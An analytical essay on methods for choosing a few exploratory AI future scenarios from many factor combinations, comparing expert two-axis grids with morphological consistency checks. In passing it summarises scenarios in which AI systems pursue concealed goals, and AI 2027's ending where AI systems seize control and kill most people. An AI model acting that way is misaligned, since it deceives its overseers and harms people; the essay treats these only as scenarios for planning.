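# Methods for selecting a small balanced set of AI future scenarios

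## From uncertain drivers to a handful of scenarios

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without trying to predict it. A team writes several accounts of how the world might develop, and an organisation tests its plans against each one. Military planners began to work this way in the 1950s, and companies such as General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell followed at the end of the 1960s (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008, *Methods of future and scenario analysis*). Governments now apply the method to artificial intelligence. For instance, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British policymakers five accounts of the world in 2030.

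Those five scenarios come from a much larger set. The document describes the future of AI through six uncertain drivers and scores each on a five-point scale, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 different worlds. The choice of which five to write up gets far less attention than the stories do, though it determines which futures an organisation will prepare for and which it may never consider.

### What an exploratory scenario is

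The word "scenario" has no agreed definition, but Kosow and Gaßner find that most authors use it to mean a description of a possible future situation together with the path that leads to it. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Forecasts describe what will happen, normative scenarios describe how to reach a target, and exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, whether or not anyone wants or expects it. Choosing a small set is mainly a problem for exploratory work, because a great many futures are possible.

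Forecasts and exploratory scenarios fail in different ways. A forecaster is wrong if the events they rate 70% likely happen only a third of the time. Exploratory scenarios have no such probabilities attached. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as out of scope, and says the real future may mix elements of all of them. The scenarios are therefore not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities need not add up to one. A scenario can also be useful without coming true, if it helps an organisation notice that a plan works only under one set of conditions.

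One reason not to forecast the most probable future and prepare only for that is that nobody has an objective way to put probabilities on deep structural change decades ahead, as Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) point out in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*. Even if good probabilities were available, *Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (2009) notes that the most probable future is not very likely when the range of futures is wide. Suppose that ten independent questions matter, and that a forecaster correctly gives 70% to the most likely answer on each. The chance that all ten answers hold is 0.7^10, a little under 3%. Real drivers are not independent, and the figure will be higher where they tend to move together, but a plan built for that single future would still be a gamble.

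*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that AI policymakers should ask how to prepare for a range of futures. It adds, from experience, that plans made for inconvenient futures often work well in easier ones. There must be exceptions, since a measure that suits an emergency can be wasteful or harmful without one. A planner with a fixed budget must also decide how much to spend on each future, and a set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't directly help with that.

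### Factors, levels and combinations

The formal methods all start by breaking the future into factors and levels. A factor is a driver whose outcome is uncertain, also called a descriptor, parameter, key factor or critical uncertainty, among other names. A level is one of a factor's possible outcomes. Choosing one level for every factor gives a combination, which is the outline of a scenario before its story is written. The morphological field is the table of all the factors and their levels, and it determines every combination that the exercise can consider.

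An invented example shows the idea. Its four factors resemble those in real AI scenario exercises, but it is far too small to be a serious model.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | slow, steady, fast |
| Access to the strongest models | few firms, wide |
| Safety techniques | weak, strong |
| Relations between leading states | rivalry, cooperation |

One combination in this field is steady progress, wide access, weak safety techniques and rivalry. It leaves almost everything open, including who builds the models, what goes wrong and when. Multiplying the number of levels for each driver gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, which one person could read through in an afternoon.

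The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to review one by one. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's example of a hypothetical Finnish electricity company has six factors, three with four levels and three with three, which already give 1,728 combinations. Ten factors with four levels each give 4^10 = 1,048,576, and reviewing them at one minute each would take two years without a break. Each new factor adds only one row to a workshop's table but multiplies the total by its number of levels, so the people adding factors hardly notice how much work they are creating.

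The problem is worse because the planner has to choose a set of combinations. The 24 combinations in the invented example can form 42,504 sets of five, and the electricity company's 1,728 can form roughly 370 billion sets of four. No one can compare that many sets by reading them, so every exercise relies on some shortcut, whether an expert's sense of what matters or an algorithm. According to Seeve and Vilkkumaa, perhaps the most common shortcut is to build the whole set on two factors and fit the others in afterwards by intuition.

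### What people ask of a set

Scenario sets are kept small because users can take in only a few scenarios. Kosow and Gaßner set the limit at four or five, beyond which people struggle to tell the scenarios apart and interpret them. They base this limit on practical experience, not an experiment, and practice varies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) expected about ten to be manageable when it built its set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Kosow and Gaßner also pass on a sensible rule of thumb, to write as few scenarios as will cover an adequate number of perspectives, but the rule doesn't define "adequate".

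Authors broadly agree on several requirements for the set besides being small. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) stresses that a plausible scenario need not be likely, and treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Each should also be internally consistent. Kosow and Gaßner give an example of an inconsistent scenario, in which research on drinking water declines while the technology for treating it leaps ahead. Each should be relevant to a decision the user faces. The set as a whole should be diverse, with scenarios that differ in structure rather than being variations on one theme. *Polyscene* adds that each scenario should challenge the organisation's conventional expectations.

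The demands on this list are hard to satisfy together because they conflict, most clearly consistency and diversity. Seeve and Vilkkumaa reduce their electricity example to three factors (competitors, customer turnover and digital technology) and look for the smallest set of combinations that includes every level of each factor at least once, while keeping the least consistent member as consistent as possible. The best set has four members and leaves out the two most consistent combinations of all. Another set includes both, but it must also include two combinations that are less consistent than any in the first set. A team that picked only the most consistent combinations would therefore lose some of the levels it had judged plausible.

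Diversity also requires more scenarios. If one factor has four levels, three scenarios cannot show them all, and showing how the levels of different factors combine takes even more. Relevance depends on who will use the scenarios. A labour ministry and a defence ministry could reasonably choose different ones from the same 24 combinations.

Plausibility and challenge also conflict, though less obviously, because people tend to find familiar things plausible. Kosow and Gaßner cite two reviews, from 2000 and 2003, which found that most scenario studies of the time considered gradual change and almost entirely overlooked sudden breaks. That finding is old and may not carry over to AI. One of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios is far from gradual, with AI outperforming expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and pursuing concealed goals. I still expect the conflict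 to persist in milder forms, because a team can only judge what could happen from what it already believes.

### Favoured-scenario bias

Favoured-scenario bias occurs when the chosen set over-represents futures that its authors already find likely, important or appealing. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe parts of this bias as tunnel vision, which directs attention to the most familiar futures, and anchoring, which pulls each story towards the first assumption the team encountered. Kosow and Gaßner compare the planner to a drunkard who looks for his key under the street lamp because the light is better there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns against anchoring plans on comfortable, seemingly probable futures.

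These accounts mostly describe a bias towards comfortable, familiar futures. With AI the bias may well run the other way, since people who spend their careers on catastrophic risk could see dramatic futures as more important and fill the set with them. In 2026 the Government Office for Science added a scenario of an economic boom with mostly secure systems, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This hints that its 2023 set had leaned towards the risks.

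A set of scenarios can be biased even when the team's probabilities are right. If a team correctly gives slow AI progress a 10% chance but publishes five scenarios that all have steady or fast progress, its readers will be unprepared for a future that has a one in ten chance of happening. Another team might be badly wrong about the odds and still publish an even spread. Better forecasting would therefore not remove the bias, and might make it worse if the team used the improved probabilities to decide what to leave out. For this reason, Seeve and Vilkkumaa do not estimate probabilities when they filter combinations, to reduce the risk of drifting towards business as usual.

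Deliberate focus is harder to separate from bias. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) spread without large-scale misuse. CFG says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because the misuse cases matter more for policy and the set had to stay manageable. CFG declared this choice of focus and gave a reason, so a reader who disagrees knows what is missing and can write the absent scenario. In favoured-scenario bias, the writers don't declare the tilt, often because they have not noticed it. But a published reason can be a rationalisation, and the effect on the user may be the same in both cases. Someone who wants to know what a government should do if open models turn out to be mostly harmless will not find that future in CFG's set.

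Another problem with the definition is that "over-representation" needs a baseline. The full field is an obvious candidate. In the invented example, fast progress appears in a third of all combinations, so a set in which four out of five scenarios have fast progress looks tilted. But splitting "fast" into "fast" and "very fast" would make the two together cover half the field, without any change in the world. Factor balance, where each level of a factor appears equally often in the chosen set, has the same weakness. There is probably no neutral baseline, so anyone who calls a set biased should say which baseline they are using.

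### Where the choices happen

Bias can enter a scenario exercise before anyone picks the final set. Kosow and Gaßner observe that such an exercise requires selective decisions at many points, and conclude that scenarios are always at least implicitly normative, including those presented as purely exploratory. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) quotes the sociologist Cynthia Selin, who calls them "always selective and political". The decisions fall at five stages, and a future excluded at one stage rarely returns at a later one.

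The team first chooses its factors. CFG began with 25 and kept nine. It dropped a global economic crisis, a public backlash against AI and a Chinese move against Taiwan because it classed them as causes of the factors it kept. They can still appear as details in a story, but the procedure doesn't ensure that any scenario includes them.

The next step is to set the levels for each driver. On the Government Office for Science's capability scale, even the lowest score means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A world in which progress stopped that year is therefore outside the field, and no later step can select it. The exclusion may be sound, but it is a judgement about what will happen, made in an exercise that does not set out to predict. CFG's nine factors are all yes-or-no questions, and a developer counts as a clear front-runner only with a lead of at least a year,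 so a lead of eleven months is treated the same as no lead.

The team then makes compatibility judgements, deciding which levels can occur together. It usually judges pairs of levels, because large problems have far fewer pairs than full combinations. Ten factors with four levels each give 720 pairs but about a million combinations. (The invented example has 30 pairs and only 24 combinations, so working through pairs saves no effort there.) A single judgement about a pair can remove many combinations. CFG ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China in a world without automated AI research, which removed 128 of its 512 combinations. A reader who thinks that governments might race on the mere expectation of a breakthrough would keep all 128.

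The fourth stage is the final selection from the remaining combinations, by discussion, vote or algorithm. For the 2023 version of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science had 13 combinations left at this point, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

The last stage is writing the story, which involves more choice than it seems to. A combination fixes an end state, but Abdelwahed and colleagues note that many different chains of events can lead to the same one. In the Government Office for Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, an AI market correction in 2028 slows economic growth for a time. None of the scenario's six scores requires this correction. The Office chose to include it, so a department that tests its plans against "Slow Burn" also tests them against that correction.

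## Choosing scenarios by expert judgement

Many teams choose scenarios without a formal procedure. Experts argue about what matters most, then write the stories that seem to follow. The best-known school of this kind is intuitive logics, also called the Shell approach because Pierre Wack made it popular at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, as Crawford notes in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*. Crawford classes it as based on plausibility, whereas other schools are based on preferred futures or probabilities. Wack wanted scenarios to make managers question their own model of reality and change it when necessary. By that standard, a set that covers the possibilities evenly still fails if no manager takes it seriously.

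### The two-axis method

Intuitive logics usually produces a grid of four scenarios built on two factors. *Teaching scenario planning*, by Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, describes the version they use with business students and top management teams. It starts from an issue facing a particular organisation, often whether what makes it successful now will keep working. Participants take turns to name one factor at a time until nobody has any left. The others may ask for clarification but may not object, because a negative reaction from a superior quickly stops people offering ideas.

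The group then sorts the factors into clusters and draws arrows to show which factors cause or precede others. Within a cluster, every factor must connect to every other, directly or through a chain of arrows. Six students studying health and education in sub-Saharan Africa sorted 81 factors on a wall into eight clusters in about an hour.

Participants name each cluster and plot it on a chart. One axis shows how much the cluster would affect the organisation's issue, and the other shows how predictable its outcome is. They pick the two most important clusters from the corner with high impact and low predictability, and give each two plausible outcomes. Combining each outcome of one cluster with each outcome of the other gives four pairings.

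Before anyone writes a story, the group checks that all four pairings could happen. If it rejects one or two of them, Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that the axes are not independent. The group then treats the two clusters as one axis and looks for another to cross with it. Under this rule, two factors that strongly constrain each other cannot both be axes, even if they are the two that matter most.

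The writers fill in the rest by judgement. They assign the outcomes of the remaining factors to the four stories and add what powerful and interested parties would do as events unfold. The organisation can then test its strategies against each story.

### Why practitioners defend it

Perhaps the best argument for relying on judgement is that participants can revise their factors and assumptions during the discussion. Formal selection works from a fixed table of factors and levels. Wright and colleagues let participants add factors at any stage, and they bring in "remarkable people", outsiders whose knowledge challenges the group's assumptions. For a project on low-cost air travel in Europe, they would consider inviting someone who knows about the future of high-speed rail. Such a person might convince the group that something it had treated as settled is uncertain, or the reverse. A team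 using a formal method can also add a factor to its table, but someone must then judge it against all the others.

Defenders also value the causal story behind each scenario. A combination of levels doesn't explain why those levels occur together, but to draw the arrows within each cluster, participants have to discuss causes before they choose anything. In their consulting work, Wright and colleagues found that the scenarios that most affected managers were plausible and discomforting, and led step by step from the present to an unwelcome future.

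The method also ties the scenarios to a decision, since participants rank clusters by their effect on one organisation's problem. Wright and colleagues argue that general "global" scenarios can treat the outside world only superficially. The people who must act on the scenarios also help to build them. *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning A training manual* (2021), which the Asian Productivity Organization wrote for its member governments, lists strategic conversations and shared visions among the benefits of foresight, along with robust strategies. If that is right, part of the value comes from the meeting itself, and a team that lets an algorithm choose the scenarios could lose it.

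Finally, the method takes little work. The compatibility check takes four judgements, compared with 720 for all the pairs in the earlier ten-factor example. A small organisation with a day to spare can manage four, but probably not 720. Outside experts are likely to be costly, though, as Wright and colleagues concede.

Most of this evidence comes from people who run scenario workshops and report what they saw, without comparing their groups to others that chose scenarios differently. Their reports are good evidence that participants find the process engaging, but much weaker evidence that participants choose the right four scenarios.

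Wright and colleagues are sceptical of using unaided judgement to compare strategies once the scenarios have been chosen. Testing m strategies against n objectives under p scenarios takes m × n × p evaluations, so five strategies, four objectives and four scenarios need 80. They cite psychological research showing that people faced with this much complexity fall back on shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important objective, so they recommend a formal technique, decision analysis. But choosing four scenarios out of thousands of combinations is at least as complex, and it isn't obvious why intuition should do better there.

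### What two axes leave to intuition

Suppose a group working on the invented example decides that pace and access have the most impact and the least predictable outcomes. It limits pace to two outcomes, slow and fast, which removes the 8 of the 24 combinations that include steady progress.

Next comes the compatibility check. Someone might object that fast progress and wide access cannot go together, because only a few firms could afford the computing power that the fastest progress requires. If the group agreed, it would have to replace one of its axes. If it doesn't, it might fill in the grid like this:

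| Pace (axis) | Access (axis) | Safety techniques (intuition) | Relations between states (intuition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | few firms | strong | cooperation |
| slow | wide | strong | cooperation |
| fast | few firms | weak | rivalry |
| fast | wide | weak | rivalry |

Each row seems plausible, since slow progress leaves more time for safety research and diplomacy. But three of the four factors vary together, so if a government's plan fails in both fast scenarios, the government cannot tell whether speed, weak safety techniques or rivalry caused the failure. The set also has no scenario that combines fast progress with strong safety techniques, which may be the future the government most wants to bring about.

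The axes did not determine these choices. Each corner of the grid can have either level of safety and either level of relations, which makes four versions of each scenario and 4^4 = 256 possible sets, so two groups could agree on the axes and still publish very different sets. In 60 of the 256, at least one level of safety or relations never appears.

Wright and colleagues address part of this problem by keeping the contents of every cluster and placing each factor's outcomes somewhere in the four stories. This would rule out the 60 sets with a missing level, but not the table above, where the lockstep remains even though both levels of safety and both levels of relations appear. A careful facilitator could notice the pattern and break it, but no step in the method requires anyone to look for it.

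Allowing only two outcomes per axis may also push a group towards extremes, although Wright and colleagues ask only that outcomes be plausible. They add that a cluster necessarily mixes good and bad developments, so no scenario is simply optimistic or pessimistic. This claim seems too strong, given how uniformly grim the fast rows look. Defining slow and fast more moderately would help, but would still leave out the outcomes in between. A defender of the method could reply that the organisation already has a plan for steady progress and needs scenarios for everything else. That reply holds for an organisation that has such a plan, but with AI it is far from certain that one exists.

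### Familiar themes

Groups that rely on intuition tend to produce the same scenarios. The clearest evidence is a 2004 paper by O'Brien, which Wright and colleagues discuss. She looked back over 15 years of teaching scenario planning to more than 1,000 participants at Warwick Business School. Participants kept choosing economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates, and many wrote one optimistic and one pessimistic future. They emphasised topics in the news, such as terrorism, and took for granted conditions they had always lived with, such as peace. O'Brien judged the results "predictable, somewhat narrow and unchallenging".

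Wright and colleagues link the influence of current news to anchoring and to the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind. Participants in an AI workshop in late 2026 would probably give that year's hacking incidents involving AI agents a large place in their scenarios, whether or not those incidents matter much for 2035.

O'Brien changed the course in response. She told participants that she expected creative work, and had them list factors individually before the group clustered them. By her account, unchallenging themes became less frequent. She doubted that a teacher can change participants' world-views, and thought a teacher could only acknowledge them as an anchor. Wright and colleagues are more hopeful, and rely on clusters that cut across the usual categories, on outsiders, and on a chart of who has power over the issue and who has an interest in it. In the African project,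 students at first treated children as having a major impact on the issue, but recognised from the chart how little power children had.

These remedies plausibly help, but the evidence for them is again the teachers' own impression. O'Brien's participants were also mainly students, often working outside their field. Experts know more, but Wright and colleagues warn that they can be too absorbed in current best practice to think beyond business as usual.

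### One detailed scenario: *AI 2027*

Experts can also choose a single future and describe it in great detail, as the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, did in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates first coding and then AI research. China steals OpenBrain's most advanced model, and AI systems improve their successors until they far surpass humans. When signs appear that the systems have goals of their own, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the systems take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, and the systems turn out to share human goals.

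*AI 2027* presents a future its writers chose because it was close to their best guess, and they describe their aim as predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explained that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. For the details, it had to choose something specific, even where every specific answer was improbable.

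Lifland also pointed out a problem with always choosing the most likely event. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier option will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in three years is about two in three. A scenario written this way is therefore unlikely as a whole, because it has too few surprises. Lifland and his co-authors tried to correct for this by feel, and he thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

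Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and thought it the more likely. They added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland adds that a success story shows which choices are decisive, and that the team feared a single ending would make readers think it more confident than it was. Writing the hopeful ending was also informative, because the team tried to write a version in which humanity had much longer than two or three months to make its systems safe, and could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic.

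The two endings cover only 2 of the 24 combinations in the invented example. Both have fast progress, the strongest models in few hands and rivalry between states for most of the story, and they differ mainly in whether safety techniques work. The charge of favoured-scenario bias hardly applies, because the authors say openly that they wrote up the future they favoured.

In exchange, they get precision. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. A definite story also gives critics something to contradict. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and makes rival predictions, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027.

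The detail also made the story much harder to revise than a table of factors and levels. Kokotajlo's median date for the key developments moved later while the team was writing, but according to Lifland, shifting the story to 2028 or changing the speed of its final phase would have taken a lot of work. The team made few such changes.

### Grading the story

*AI 2027* attaches dates to its numbers, so it can be checked against events. Kokotajlo drew some encouragement from a scenario he published in 2021, which anticipated large American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027* also lists the 2021 scenario's errors. The export controls came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted, and a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not appear.

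In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the new scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. It estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track, though some were easy, and one long passage about how developers train models was already true when the scenario was published.

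| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, up from 72% | Best score 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October 2025 |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months between the top American companies |

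The 65% depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors consider a less central sign of progress, so they averaged within categories first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for coding tasks also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

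Later assessments were much higher. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in August. Some of the rise may come from the method, since they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. They also recorded clear misses. A survey showed no rise in the public salience of AI, and China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, although the story has it doing so by mid-2026.

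Then in November METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for the company's Claude models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is one measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the earlier grades. But in nine months the *AI 2027* team went from finding their story too fast to finding it too slow on AI-driven acceleration, which drives its plot. This suggests that an interim grade is weak evidence of whether they picked the right future.

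The authors also graded their own predictions, and grading cannot test the most important parts of the story. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that claims about whether an AI system shares human goals cannot be tested until something goes wrong. Above all, grading measures the accuracy of a forecast, so a pace multiplier cannot show which other scenarios should have been selected alongside this one.

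### Vivid detail and perceived likelihood

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it feel more probable. Psychologists use the term conjunction fallacy for the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. This breaks the rule that P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which holds because A happens in every case where both happen. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. They asked another group only about the breakdown. The first group gave a higher probability. The invasion supplied a cause for the breakdown, which made it easier to imagine.

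The worry applies to *AI 2027*. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that the team gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the scenario's AI systems develop. The full race ending includes those goals, so it cannot be more probable than that, and the dates, the theft and the vote lower its probability further. But Lifland also said that one benefit of a scenario is that it feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument.

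Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly reply that improbable details are unavoidable. Whatever happens will include many specific events that nobody would have thought likely, so readers should judge the general course of the story and treat the details as examples. A scenario can avoid this problem only by being too vague to be wrong. This defends their own beliefs well, but it doesn't address the objection, which concerns what readers come to believe. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later, which means they had thought the key moment would more likely than not come after 2027. The title may be more to blame for that confusion than the vivid writing.

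Using four equally detailed stories should reduce the problem, because detail then makes no story seem more likely than the others. All four may still seem too likely compared with futures that nobody wrote up, and experiments would be needed to measure how much this affects real users. Defenders of intuitive logics cannot simply write duller stories, because the believable chain of causes that makes managers pay attention also makes a story seem more likely than it is.

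With a single story, nothing offsets the effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly agreed with the November forecasts, worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline scenario instead of a possibility. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should events take longer. *AI 2027* can expose the first fault, but exposing the second takes a story with slower progress, and both of its endings follow from the same fast year. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, leaving the rest of the set for other people to write.

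## Ruling out combinations that cannot occur together

Users of the two-axis method check only four pairings for compatibility, while morphological analysis covers every combination of the factors' levels. A group lists all its factors and their levels, asks whether each pair of levels could occur together, and discards every combination that contains an impossible pair. The group doesn't have to decide which two factors matter most, and no combination of these levels is left out just because nobody thought of it. The group later picks its set from the combinations that remain.

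Groups often rule out combinations that could occur. When they do, the method doesn't fit its supporters' description of it as starting from every possibility and removing only what cannot happen.

### From rocket engines to defence planning

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the 1940s. He used it to classify astronomical objects, develop jet and rocket propulsion, and think through the law of space travel. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* sets out Zwicky's procedure in five steps. The user states the problem, breaks it into factors and levels, builds a table of all combinations, removes the inconsistent ones and picks the best of those left. Picking the best option works for an engineer choosing an engine, but a scenario planner needs several futures that are useful together, and the procedure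 offers little help with choosing them.

By the 1970s Russell Rhyne had adapted the idea to social and political futures under the name field anomaly relaxation. The "field" comes from the social theorist Lewin, who thought of people as living within fields of interactions with other people and events, according to Libarynth's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*. Users of the method sketch how the future might unfold, build a table of factors and levels, and eliminate the pairs that cannot coexist. They then arrange the remaining combinations on a tree whose branches show how one state of the world could turn into another.

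In the early 1990s researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency set out to model problems that they could not usefully express in numbers. According to Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, they thought they were inventing something new until they learned of Zwicky's work. In 1995 they added software that let users fix one or more levels and immediately see which levels of the other factors remained possible, given the group's judgements. In a model of climate conflicts, for example, users could choose a temperature rise and a region, then see the physical consequences and the kinds of conflict that might follow. By 2009 the method had been used in about 80 projects on defence, policy and organisation.

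### Judging pairs instead of whole futures

As the ten-factor example showed, large fields have far fewer pairs than combinations. With N factors of v levels each, there are ½N(N − 1)v² pairs and v^N combinations. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives figures for fields with four levels per factor. Nine factors produce 576 pairs and 262,144 combinations. A tenth factor adds only 144 pairs but quadruples the number of combinations.

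In the ten-factor field, any two levels of different factors appear together in 4^8 = 65,536 combinations, so a single judgment that they cannot occur together rules out all of those combinations, even if the judgment is mistaken.

In *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, Duczynski describes building scenarios for an Australian special operations headquarters from seven factors, including political will, regional stability and the state of the economy. The field had 14,400 combinations and 334 pairs. His group answered "no" to about a quarter of the pairs, which left 403 combinations, or less than 3% of the field. So few remained because each combination contains 21 pairs, and a "no" to any one of them rules it out. Duczynski also quotes Rhyne, who found that the check normally removed about 999 of every 1,000 combinations.

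According to daemon.be's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, Rhyne asked his groups, "Can we think of a pattern within which these two factors might coexist?" A pair is kept if anyone can imagine a coherent world that contains both factors, however unlikely that world is.

Before the group compares the levels of two factors, Ritchey's facilitator asks whether the factors constrain each other directly. If they don't, the group skips all the pairs of levels between them. This helps avoid counting the same constraint twice. In the invented example, pace and relations between states might each constrain access to the strongest models. Someone who feels that pace and relations also clash should ask whether their links to access already explain that impression, because a second rule could wrongly remove combinations that the rules on access allow. Ritchey finds that beginners often make this mistake because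 they look for incompatibilities between every pair of factors.

If two factors are directly connected, the group works through their levels pair by pair. It judges only whether two levels can coexist, not which one influences the other, although participants may argue from causes. This tends to expose vague definitions, because participants cannot agree whether two levels fit together until they agree on what the levels mean. Ritchey calls the procedure a "garbage detector" for this reason and expects groups to rewrite their factors several times. Exposing vague definitions is probably the least disputed benefit of the pair check, and it doesn't depend on whether the exclusions turn out to be right.

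Ritchey also insists that the group write down its reasons during the meeting, before people forget them. Duczynski's table of answers shows why. His group decided that Australian society could stay cohesive during mass destruction elsewhere in the world, but not during major multinational wars. The table gives no reason, so a reader cannot tell whether the answer was deliberate or a mistake. Five other cells contain "Y/N", which suggests that the group could not always settle on an answer.

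### What counts as "cannot"

People exclude pairs for three kinds of reason, which Ritchey calls formal, empirical and normative. A formal exclusion rests on a logical contradiction. In a 1990s study of Sweden's bomb shelters, a level of one factor was to build shelters only in the largest cities, and a level of another was to give everyone in the country a shelter of the same quality. One factor came from an economic and technical study and the other from a government programme, so the contradiction showed the client that its own documents were inconsistent. Ritchey did not regard it as a flaw in the model.

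Empirical exclusions rest on knowledge of how the world works. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, the group ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody can currently do that. Normative exclusions remove things that could happen but that the group thinks should not. Swedish fire chiefs said a rescue service could be given specialised equipment without proper training, but they excluded that combination as bad policy.

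The fire chiefs could sensibly exclude these mismatches because they were choosing how to organise their own services. The same exclusion would be a mistake in an exploratory scenario, because undesirable futures can still happen. Ritchey reports that such mismatches had caused problems in the past. If the chiefs had been asking what state a rescue service might be in ten years later, their rule would have excluded a failure they already knew about.

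Anyone who accepts the definitions must accept an exclusion based on a logical contradiction. Experts can reasonably disagree about empirical exclusions, and normative exclusions are openly based on preference. Ritchey says that logical contradictions usually make up only a small part of the constraints in a model. Most of a group's exclusions therefore depend on judgement, although the finished table marks every exclusion with the same X.

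Even logical contradictions depend on how the group defines its levels. Suppose a team working on the invented example wants to exclude wide access together with cooperation between states. It might argue that states would not sign an AI agreement they could not enforce, and that they could not enforce one once anyone could run the strongest models. This is an empirical claim, and a critic could reply that states may cooperate precisely because wide access threatens all of them. But if the team had defined cooperation as a treaty that limits who may hold the strongest models, the pair would be contradictory by definition and the critic would have no empirical claim to dispute, even though the team's opinion would still be hidden in the definition.

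People can also mistake normative judgements for empirical ones. A participant might say that fast progress cannot occur with weak safety techniques, because no responsible company would allow it. This may only express how the participant thinks companies ought to behave, even though it is worded as a prediction. Accepting the claim would also rule out the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Ritchey warns both that people use doubtful facts to conceal ethical concerns and that they present ideology as evidence.

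### One judgement about Russia

Johansen's own case shows how much an empirical exclusion can affect the result. For a Norwegian defence study in 2007, his group described external threats to the country by four factors: actor, goal, method and means. The field had 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations and 176 pairs, and only 12 of the combinations passed the check. Johansen grouped these into six scenario classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

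Among other pairs, the group excluded a state attacker combined with military control of all of Norway. The only candidate it could identify was Russia, which it judged to lack the capacity to do this then or in the foreseeable future. This also ruled out every combination in which the attacker's goal was regime change, because the group thought regime change required full control of the territory.

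Regime change appears in 192 of the 768 combinations, but most of these also contain other excluded pairs. Based on the exclusions Johansen reports, reversing the judgement about Russia would restore only one combination, in which a state uses large-scale force to seize the country and replace its government. Yet this is the gravest threat a defence ministry can face, and none of the six classes includes it. The number of combinations an exclusion removes is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters.

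The exclusion also fits badly with Johansen's case for the method. He says a scenario belongs in the set because it might happen, whatever its probability, and he criticises methods built on driving forces for clustering around the most likely developments. Yet his consistency test excludes combinations that rest on "highly improbable" assumptions, so likelihood still affects which scenarios are included. The pair would probably have survived under Rhyne's question, since it isn't hard to imagine a world in which Russia rebuilds its forces over many years.

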